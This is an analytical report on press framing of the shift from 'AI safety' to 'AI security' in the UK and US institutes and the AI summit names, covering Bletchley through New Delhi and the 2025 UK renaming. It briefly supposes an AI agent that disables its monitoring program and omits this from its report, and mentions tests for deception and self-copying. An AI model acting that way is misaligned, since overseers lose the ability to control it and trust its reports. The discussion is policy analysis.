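# How the press covered the move from "AI safety" to "AI security"

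## The institutes, the summits and the difference between safety and security

In November 2023 the British government launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced artificial intelligence, and the American government announced an AI Safety Institute of its own. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (here called the UK institute). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and had a third name by October 2026 (it is here called the US centre, whatever its name at the time). Over the same period the word "safety" dropped out of the title of the international AI summits. Reporters disagreed about what these changes meant. Some wrote that governments were giving up on the risks of AI, some that they were focusing on fewer risks, and others that little had changed except the names.

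### Testing without a veto

A government AI testing body evaluates a company's model, ideally before the public can use it, by running sets of tasks that show what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. These evaluations typically cover hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), evaluations were central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes, alongside research, technical standards and cooperation with companies and other governments, and none of the three had regulatory power.

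The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations are not a pass/fail test, and that it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still described the institute as unable to compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block its deployment.

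Testers therefore need a developer's permission to see its model. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their systems. That November he again announced an agreement on early access. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, a report for Time, found the second announcement "light on details". Sunak did not explain how it differed from the first, or whether governments would receive a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or only a connection for sending it questions. The American arrangement also relied on agreements. About a year after the founding, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had signed testing agreements with leading AI companies and completed pre-release testing of one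 new model.

So neither government had a legal power to give up when it renamed its institute. Either could still drop a type of test, cut a budget or end a relationship with a developer.

### The founding remits

Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023 in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it and that they should not be "marking their own homework", but he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The new institute would examine new types of AI for every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). A week later, the UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated this range and described the most extreme risk as "humanity losing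 control of AI completely".

The founding document turned this into four areas for early testing. One was "dual-use capabilities", meaning skills that a malicious person could use for anything from cybercrime to large-scale disinformation. Another was societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms, discrimination and effects on democracy. Testers would also attack the safeguards built into AI systems to see where they failed. The fourth area was loss of control, where tests would look for a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. The sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope" appears earlier in the document, and later coverage had good reason to quote it.

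The team had already changed its name before the 2025 renaming. Araujo and colleagues trace it back to a Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute two months later.

The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the first summit. The administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities and run its own tests. It would also give regulators technical guidance on subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated content, privacy and algorithmic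 discrimination. Any binding rule would have to come from those regulators. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also used the word "security", promising standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of AI models.

The British launch and the American announcement both fell in the week of the first summit, at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Three more followed:

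- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: AI Safety Summit
- May 2024, Seoul, South Korea: AI Seoul Summit
- February 2025, Paris, France: AI Action Summit
- February 2026, New Delhi, India: AI Impact Summit

Even at Bletchley, the meaning of "safety" was unsettled. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that the summit had at first seemed almost entirely devoted to distant dangers, and that discussion of nearer ones came in late. Sunak's remit ranged from bias to loss of control, so "safety" covered two sets of worries that often belonged to different people.

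### Two words and three cases

In ordinary English, an engineer looks after the safety of an aircraft and a guard looks after the security of the airport. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases the distinction on intent. It defines an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it is resilient to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

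They illustrate the difference with an example. Alice worries that noise on the line will garble her message to Bob, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again from the text he receives, and if the two differ, something changed on the way. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can also compute a new checksum for the altered text, and Bob won't notice. To detect this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The damage may be the same in both cases, but guarding against an opponent takes a different precaution from guarding against accidents.

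Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), opens with the British renaming and borrows a different test, based on the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Zhao complains that Chinese has a single everyday word, *anquan*, for both. English has two words, but there is still no agreement on where the line between them runs, as three cases show.

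When a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware (software that damages or spies on other people's computers), a person means harm, so by the test of intent this is a security matter. Most officials would call it one. The test of direction gives a less clear answer, since the model is the means of attack, not the target. Under the definitions in the UK government's founding document, it is a safety matter. "AI safety" meant preventing harms from AI whether "deliberate or accidental", while "AI security" meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. By those definitions, an AI Security Institute would guard models against hackers, a much smaller job than ministers had in mind in 2025.

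A hiring tool that discriminates is the easiest of the three cases to classify. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the AI Risk Management Framework Workshop*, Nelson (2022) reported hearing from immigrants and caregivers whom software had removed from pools of job applicants, with no way to appeal. Nobody had attacked the software, and the employer may not have known what it was doing. Lin and colleagues place bias under safety, and it is hard to see how it could count as security by either test. If a government takes the word "security" literally, work on bias is the most likely to be cut.

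An AI agent that evades its operators raises both safety and security concerns. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with access to files and tools. Suppose one switches off the program that monitors it while finishing a job, and leaves this out of its report. No human attacker is involved, and Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives, meaning goals that depart from what people intended, among the concerns of safety. Yet the operators face a system that works around their defences, as Eve does, and the sensible precautions (narrow permissions, logs the agent cannot edit, a sealed-off computer) come from security.

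Specialists disagree about whether AI security covers threats from the AI itself. In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* defined security as stopping malicious actors "other than the model itself". Four months later, in *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues included the containment of "potentially malicious AI agents" in AI security. The experts they convened ranked the study of AI systems attacking their own host computers among the ten most cost-effective things the field could do. Some of these authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which could benefit from a broad definition. But the experts also put a standard vocabulary in their top ten, which suggests that people in the field do not consider the terms settled either.

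When the institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, a reporter could reasonably suppose that it had also dropped its work on loss of control, or that it had kept that work as a security problem. Anyone who remembered that its remit had covered both safety and security from the beginning could conclude that the new name didn't settle which was true.

### What framing means

When a reporter chooses between these, media scholars call it framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a short article that tried to pull together scattered uses of the idea, defined it as selecting certain parts of a situation and giving them "salience", or making them easier to notice and remember. A complete frame includes a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression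 the judgement and American support for the other side the remedy. Many stories include only some of the four.

Framing can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. What a frame leaves out therefore matters as much as what it includes, and Entman thought that journalists could follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey a one-sided picture. He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it.

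He also noted, following the sociologist William Gamson, that a single term, such as "affirmative action", can contain a frame. "Safety institute" is another such term. Anyone who hears it assumes that there is a danger and an official whose job is to reduce it. Removing the word "safety" therefore looks like news, even if the staff's work hasn't changed.

### Three readings and how to check them

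In the retreat reading, a government is abandoning or downgrading work on AI risks, usually because of political or commercial pressure. This reduces protection, and the remedy is to restore the work. *Position* (2026), an academic paper on verifying safety claims, comes close to this reading under the heading "The Verification Retreat". It treats both renamings and the summit titles as part of a common shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. It also grants that each change had its own cause, and its claim is about the "dominant public frame", meaning emphasis, which a government could change without cancelling any tests.

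The narrowing reading holds that some risks were dropped while work on others continued. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published an early version of this argument, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), on the day of the British renaming. The group warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" towards harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud. It worried mainly about systems that malfunction in power grids or financial markets without anyone intending harm, and left open whether bias was a worthwhile subject. It compared the narrower focus to vetting a pilot while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane.

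The relabelling reading is that the name changed but the work stayed largely the same. This frame identifies no problem and calls for no remedy, which may make it a weaker news story. The Center for AI Policy conceded that a name change "can be just that" before arguing that this one was more than that.

Four checks help to tell the readings apart: the official remit, money and staff, published work, and access to models.

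| Check | If retreat | If narrowing | If relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Risk work goes, or becomes minor | Some risks go, others stay | Same risks, new wording |
| Money and staff | Sharp cuts | Steady overall, with some teams closed or moved | Steady |
| Published work | Dries up or changes subject | Stops on the dropped risks only | Continues on the same subjects |
| Access to models | Early testing lapses | Continues for the remaining risks | Continues |

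Some of these checks are better than others. A remit is quick to read but can be too vague to help. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which would fit any of the three readings. Budgets are harder to misrepresent, and a baseline exists. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported around £100 million and dozens of researchers for the UK institute, and $10 million and about a dozen staff for the US centre. Publications lag, because a paper published in the month after a renaming reports work begun well before it. Access to models is the best evidence that an institute is testing at all, but it could keep all its access agreements while testing for fewer dangers.

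Months before either renaming, Araujo and colleagues recorded a complaint that the first institutes were already specialising too much and might be neglecting fairness and bias. Sunak had promised work on bias in 2023, so its removal in 2025 was a narrowing compared with what he promised, but it may have been a smaller change from what the institutes were actually doing.

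## The summit names: Safety, Action, Impact

### Seoul drops the word

Britain and South Korea dropped "safety" from the title of the second summit, in May 2024, which they called the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's official event page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, uses that name. Much of the coverage of the Paris summit in February 2025 nonetheless treated the word's removal as new.

Few outlets seem to have noticed that the Seoul summit's name dropped "safety". TechInformed, a business technology site, did, and offered two guesses under the heading "Where did the 'safety' go?" The first was that the organisers needed a new name because London already had an annual event called the AI Summit. That is hard to believe, since removing "safety" makes the two names more alike. The second was that they wanted to talk about more than safety, and the programme supports this. The UK government's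 *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders' session as "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future".

Other sources kept using the old name for the Seoul meeting. The policy tracker Digital Watch listed it as *AI Safety Summit 2024*. The following February, GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) described the event as a "safety" summit in both 2023 and 2024. This small error makes Paris look like a sharper break from the earlier summits than it was.

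The Seoul summit left "safety" out of its title but still produced agreements on it. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits Bletchley with establishing the idea of a safety institute and Seoul with giving it international scale. By that account, Seoul did about as much for AI safety as Bletchley did.

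### Why the French chose "Action"

France had already announced the title "AI Action Summit" for the third meeting. In July 2024 Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the choice on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for officials and AI experts. She said the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She added that people had already seen two summits and needed to hear that governments were "not just meeting to meet". A week later, Axios based a headline on her second reason, *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

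Bouverot's two reasons support different readings. If the word "safety" holds people back, dropping it is a deliberate change of priorities, and a reporter would be right to call it one. But a complaint about meetings that produce only promises could lead to more checking of AI companies. Bouverot went some way toward this when the host, Tammy Haddad, objected that voluntary commitments mean nobody is checking. Bouverot agreed and said that France wanted technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them.

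She also said testing was "a track where we want to continue", and that France was following the work of the network of safety institutes. She said governments would keep their national security tests to themselves, but she thought results on matters such as privacy had to be public, partly because people in countries without an institute had no idea what was going on. But in the same interview she asked what red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or frontier models meant to citizens around the world. She would rather the summit talked about detecting cancers, changing education and dealing with climate change.

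Joe Biden was still president when Bouverot gave the interview, and she remarked that nobody knew how the American election would turn out. The Trump administration therefore cannot have caused the French change of name, although later coverage often treated the two as part of the same story.

By February 2025 the hosts were describing the earlier summits a little more warmly. In the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron's list of priorities begins with building trusted AI systems, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits". In her introduction, Bouverot promises "a shift from science fiction to reality". She was writing about making the technology less mysterious, but people who had discussed the loss of control at Bletchley could have read the phrase as a criticism of them.

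Fortune reported that the organisers had confined safety to part of one of the summit's five tracks. The track list in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), an article for the website Tech Policy Press, supports this: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. Neuillé found that the Bletchley and Seoul discussions continued under "trust in AI", which was no longer the central pillar, and read the new name as a sign of a "growth-oriented agenda". He quoted Bouverot's explanation of the name in full but left out what she had said about testing. He did report that France, which had dropped "safety" from the summit's name, announced its own equivalent of an AI safety institute, INESIA, on 3 February, a week before the summit opened.

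### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke on 11 February. His delegation included nobody from the US centre. He began by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which he correctly noted had been the summit's title "a couple of years ago". He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

The press quoted these lines widely. *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), a National Public Radio report, put them near the top. The presenter introduced the report by saying that the summits were "becoming less and less about safety". The Spectator's *Read*, which printed the speech, led with another line, Vance's claim that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He argued that when a large established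 company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

The transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), also includes a qualification near the end that got much less attention. Vance said none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* omits this but quotes his promise, two sentences later, not to "squander" the opportunity. The reports in the Financial Times and Computer Weekly omit the qualification too. This is selection in Entman's sense, but a mild case. Roll Call counts 95 sentences in the speech, and giving the qualification equal weight with the rest would have misled readers more.

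Vance's promises were mostly about security. He said his government would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and keep hostile states from acquiring AI capabilities that threatened the public. He also mentioned bias, but he meant "ideological bias". His example, an image generator that drew George Washington as a black man, was very different from the hiring software Nelson had heard about in 2022.

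Vance plainly put safety below growth in the speech, which supports the view that the administration was retreating from safety as a priority. He announced nothing about testing, budgets or access to models, and a journalist could not tell from the speech what would happen to the US centre.

Supporters and critics of JD Vance's speech both described safety as losing ground, but they disagreed about whether that was welcome. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting European-style caution. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. In Britain, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, described "winter winds" blowing through the field,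 but said a new spring might not be far off.

### The declaration that two governments would not sign

Around 60 governments and regional bodies, including China, India and the European Union, signed a declaration at the end of the summit. The United States and Britain did not, although both had signed similar texts at earlier summits.

The main reports include no official American explanation for refusing to sign. Unique Tokens' copy of the Financial Times story, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, cites an official from a signatory country who said the Americans disliked the language about multilateralism. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* adds that they reportedly objected to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Both accounts are second-hand, though they are consistent with the speech.

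A British government spokesperson told reporters that the government agreed with much of the text but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, attributed the refusal partly to a wish to stay aligned with the United States.

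The document is consistent with the official reason. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does not contain the word "security", though "secure" appears twice in lists of desirable qualities. Britain put "security" into the name of its institute three days later, so ministers probably had not invented the concern for the occasion. This evidence does not rule out that they also wanted to please Washington.

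Headlines differed widely in how they described the declaration that the US and UK refused to sign. Ars Technica ran the Financial Times story under a headline about an "AI safety declaration", while the copy on Unique Tokens has the neutral "summit declaration on AI". Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* also used "safety", as did Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), though Semafor's first sentence describes a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Others named a different quality, such as The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* and Neowin's *US and UK refuse to join global declaration on trustworthy AI*. The BBC named no quality, and neither did *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

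Most of these words come from a single line of the declaration, in which the signatories promise to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The Financial Times opened its story with the last three adjectives, while the BBC quoted "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Both were accurate, but they would have given readers different impressions of the declaration.

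Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the declaration's full official title as "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The word "safety" appears four times in the text. It comes first in a long list of questions for global reflection, ahead of human rights and intellectual property. The signatories also say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", and they commend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley for advancing cooperation on AI safety. So CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. But the declaration contains nothing about testing models before release, safety institutes or loss of control. The only risk the signatories promise to "keep addressing" is a societal one, the risk to information integrity, which roughly means misinformation.

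"AI safety declaration" is therefore a poor description, because it makes refusing to sign look like turning against safety. Some of the strongest objections to the text came from people who wanted more safety in it. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that it failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". A government might refuse to sign because the text took safety too seriously or not seriously enough, and Britain's stated objection, at least on national security, was the latter.

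The BBC and Computer Weekly both reported a fair criticism of Britain. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the government risked its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and ethical AI by refusing to sign the text. This criticism concerns Britain's reputation, and it holds even if the text was weak.

### Two ways of reading Paris

Analysts who had followed the earlier summits mostly agreed that safety had moved to the margins, but they were less clear about whether work on it had suffered. In DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott, who was in Paris, concluded that attention had shifted "almost exclusively" to competition. He cited Macron's promise that Europe would "simplify" its rules and an announcement by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of €50 billion of public money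 for AI on top of €150 billion from companies. Scott also wrote, though his headline omits this, that safety was still in the final text and would "continue to play a role".

Laura Caroli's analysis for CSIS found the biggest shift in the summit's name, which she took to mean a move from an "exclusive focus on safety" to "AI adoption". This overstates both the earlier focus on safety and the turn to adoption. Seoul had already added innovation and inclusion, and Bouverot explained "Action" in terms of concrete results. Caroli is more convincing on what happened at the summit. The British had capped Bletchley at 100 people, while Paris drew more than 1,000, including dozens of heads of state. Many companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had kept them, but none presented its safety framework on stage, and they showed new products instead.

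Roughly 100 side events took place around the summit, and some dealt with loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, with more than 100 contributors, and published it a week before the leaders met. Caroli saw him at one side event after another. She concluded that the discussion of safety went on among "very motivated international stakeholders", away from the main stage.

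Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), in which members of the institute recall the week, shows the same split. Rob Reich deplored the "demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought". Riana Pfefferkorn, describing the side events, was struck by how deep and varied safety research had become, and by how much of it dealt with present-day harms. The two had probably attended different sessions, and a reporter with one pass and two days would have spent most of the time at the ones Reich attended.

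In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that the change was good for the testing institutes. His title refers to a complaint by Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy argued that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse warnings of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a term broad enough to cover real dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while satisfying the people worried about extinction. As a result, he wrote, the public took the new institutes for "hot-beds of concern about existential risk", when in his view they spent their time on the real dangers. He thought that Paris removed the term's worst association and that the British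 renaming then brought the institute's image into line with its work, but that testing bodies were still needed "under whatever name".

MacCarthy read the change mainly as a narrowing, with some relabelling, and he approved of most of the narrowing. But he counted algorithmic bias among the real risks and thought it would be "unfortunate" if governments downgraded that as well. He also regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the declaration, because their signatures would have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks". Ars Technica's readers knew the document as an AI safety declaration, but MacCarthy saw it as a chance to sideline what most people understood by AI safety.

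One weakness in MacCarthy's case is that loss of control was one of the four areas the UK institute announced for early testing in 2023, so it was part of the institute's official work as well as its image. He also calls the danger "speculative" and "far-fetched" without arguing for either. The Oxford institute shared his relief at the end of "AI safety" rhetoric, but its reason was that the Paris text addressed common concerns such as sustainability, human rights and the future of work. Anyone who cares most about those could reasonably think the agenda had grown.

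### New Delhi and "Impact"

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts explained that the name "Impact" reflected their aim to move from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact", according to IndiaAI's *About the Summit*. This is close to Bouverot's second reason for "Action", and it's a little awkward that each new summit has promised to move beyond talk. But India also had its own reason. This was the first of the summits in the Global South, and the government wanted to discuss who benefits from AI while a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power. The risks the hosts named were disruption to jobs, worsening bias and rising energy use.

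Several outlets treated the name "Impact" as the latest step away from safety. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described "a decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the technology's benefits. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) stated more cautiously that "AI safety" was no longer the "organizing frame". The online encyclopedia entry *India AI Impact Summit 2026* cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's view that the sequence of titles seemed to reflect a move away from safety and governance. Even the AI Now Institute, whose director had criticised Bletchley's attention to distant dangers, wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) that the original safety vision "has diluted over time".

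Indian writers more often took the name to signal a change in who AI was for. CIOL's *India's AI Impact Summit stands apart with its focus on impact* (2026) said the question at Bletchley had been how to control powerful systems, and was now who AI was working for. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* took India's argument to be that AI will matter politically only if it reaches beyond English-speaking city dwellers. It added that India had begun with use "instead of beginning with fear", though frontier risk and model safety "were not absent". Kumar (2026), in *Beyond 'Safety'*, wrote that the summit had moved both from north to south and from "cautionary 'safety'" to "desirable 'impact'".

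The two readings are compatible, but they have different consequences. If the new audience has its own worries, a summit on access and languages has added risks to the agenda, and it isn't obvious that the older ones had to be dropped. If leaders have simply lost interest in danger, the larger audience doesn't make up for that.

Safety was still one of the seven themes around which the hosts organised the discussions, much the same share on paper as in Paris. The theme, called "Safe and Trusted AI", aimed to let all countries take part in overseeing the technology. An international panel of experts also published a report ahead of the summit, as Bengio's group had done the year before. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, said the emphasis on global cooperation and shared tools "almost seemed like a shift back" to Bletchley. The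 comparison concerns how governments worked together, so it doesn't show that catastrophic risks had returned to the centre.

The summit had dropped "safety" from its name, but speakers at a session on the last day wanted the word to cover more than it had at Bletchley. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum opened the session by complaining that people too often discuss safety in technical terms, such as benchmarks and red teaming, when harm comes largely from the institutions that use AI. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's AI strategy, defined safety as "the protection of people, not only systems". Sara Hooker, who runs an AI company, doubted that any model is safe for everyone and wanted developers to report which languages their safety tests cover.

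In the same session, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall mentioned that a network in this field has "measurement" rather than "safety" in its name because of political preferences. Insiders rarely describe a relabelling publicly, but this is a single remark in a panel discussion, and we can't tell from it whether the work changed too.

Brookings reported that the United States, which had refused to sign the declaration in Paris, endorsed the one in New Delhi. It took this as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. The refusal in Paris therefore looks more like an objection to that particular text than to signing any AI summit declaration.

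### Separate causes, one direction

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from May 2026, made the most careful attempt to connect all these names. It argued that the changes had separate causes but all moved away from checking for catastrophic risks.

Seth and Sankarapu propose, roughly, that unrelated causes can produce a common direction if the same pressures act on everyone. They describe an "incentive gradient" made up of the rush to release products, competition between nations and the convenience of tests that are easy to run. Nobody coordinates these pressures, but all of them favour quick checks of a model's behaviour over slower work on what happens inside it. Seth and Sankarapu call this a qualitative claim, not a proven trend, and use the gradient as a prior, a starting estimate that later evidence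 can revise.

They don't say what the independent causes were, but the history of the summits mostly supports the claim that the changes were independent. France chose "Action" before Trump's election, for its own reasons, and India chose "Impact" with the Global South in mind. Britain is the doubtful case, because several observers suspected it of following Washington. If the changes were independent, one of them is poor evidence of what another government intended. Some reporters linked them anyway, including Reich, who described the British renaming as a shift that "reverberated beyond Paris". Still, the argument seems right that when governments with such different motives all drop the word "safety", it has probably lost some of its political value.

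The common direction is less clear than the argument suggests. From the same starting point, the Paris declaration moved towards jobs, energy and access, Vance towards growth and the protection of American technology, and Britain, that same week, towards national security. The difference hardly matters to someone worried about loss of control, but it matters a great deal to someone worried about discrimination, since the Paris text at least promised inclusive AI.

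The institutional evidence for the retreat consists largely of the names. Seth and Sankarapu report that testing itself grew, and they list the UK institute first among the bodies that had expanded their voluntary access to models before release.

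## February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

On Friday 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The government published a press release and the text of his speech the same day. Ten days later Kyle wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee and made a written statement to Parliament. These four official explanations differ slightly on what was changing, and almost all the early coverage relied on the press release.

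### What was new

In the press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle's department explained that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department also announced three practical changes:

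- The institute would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its subjects would be how to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.
- The institute would assess the risks of advanced AI with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre.
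- The government had signed an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, to look for uses of AI in public services and scientific research.

The defence work may have been less of a change than it sounded, because Kyle wrote in a letter ten days later that the two groups of scientists were already collaborating closely. The Anthropic agreement was arranged by another new government team, the Sovereign AI unit, rather than by the institute. But the institute tests Anthropic's models, and by announcing the agreement and the renaming together, the government invited reporters to connect them.

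In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", meaning whether or not the developer lets other people download them. Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public. The founding document of 2023 had already covered open models, so the main change was the attention to a model's country of origin. Kyle had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, a few minutes earlier in the speech.

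The press release contains no budget or staff numbers for the new team and no announcement that any existing team will close, so reporters could learn almost nothing from it about whether the institute was shrinking. It does describe the remit, and the argument that followed was mostly about two sentences in that description.

### "Will not focus" and "won't change"

The department said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", while Kyle said that its work "won't change". These statements seem to contradict each other, because the founding document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things the institute would test for. They could both be true if the institute had never done much about bias, but then it is odd that the department mentioned the subject.

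Kyle continued to switch between the future tense, which suggests a change of policy, and the present tense, which suggests there was none. In Munich he said that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they are scientists, not politicians. On 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on such issues. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, headed AI Security Institute, he said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias and that the new name reflects the priorities "they have always focussed on".

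The phrase about deciding what counts as bias also shifts the subject a little. The 2023 document had promised to test models for bias, which is different from deciding what bias is. Kyle is partly right, though, because measuring bias requires choosing a standard of fairness, and people disagree about that choice for political reasons. Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent raises fewer such disputes.

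Kyle's reason for mentioning freedom of speech is less clear. None of the four areas for early testing in 2023 concerned it. The nearest were disinformation and manipulation, and a government that tests for those might be accused of wanting to police opinions. Kyle may have wanted to rule that out, perhaps with American listeners in mind, but none of the documents gives a reason. Several reporters concluded that the institute had dropped its work on misinformation as well as bias, which is a reasonable guess, but the press release doesn't mention misinformation.

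Kyle wrote in the letter that his department was still addressing bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system does what its makers claim. In 2023, Sunak's government had promised to examine the most advanced models for bias. Kyle did not claim that either programme would do this, so that work seems to have been dropped, at least on paper.

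### How the first stories read it

Much of the early coverage came from technology and trade titles, two of which presented the change as a retreat. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* opened by describing the Labour government as "unburdened by those pesky ethics". It said the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. It was wrong to include the risks of AI, because the department had promised work on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", and fraud committed with AI is also an AI risk.

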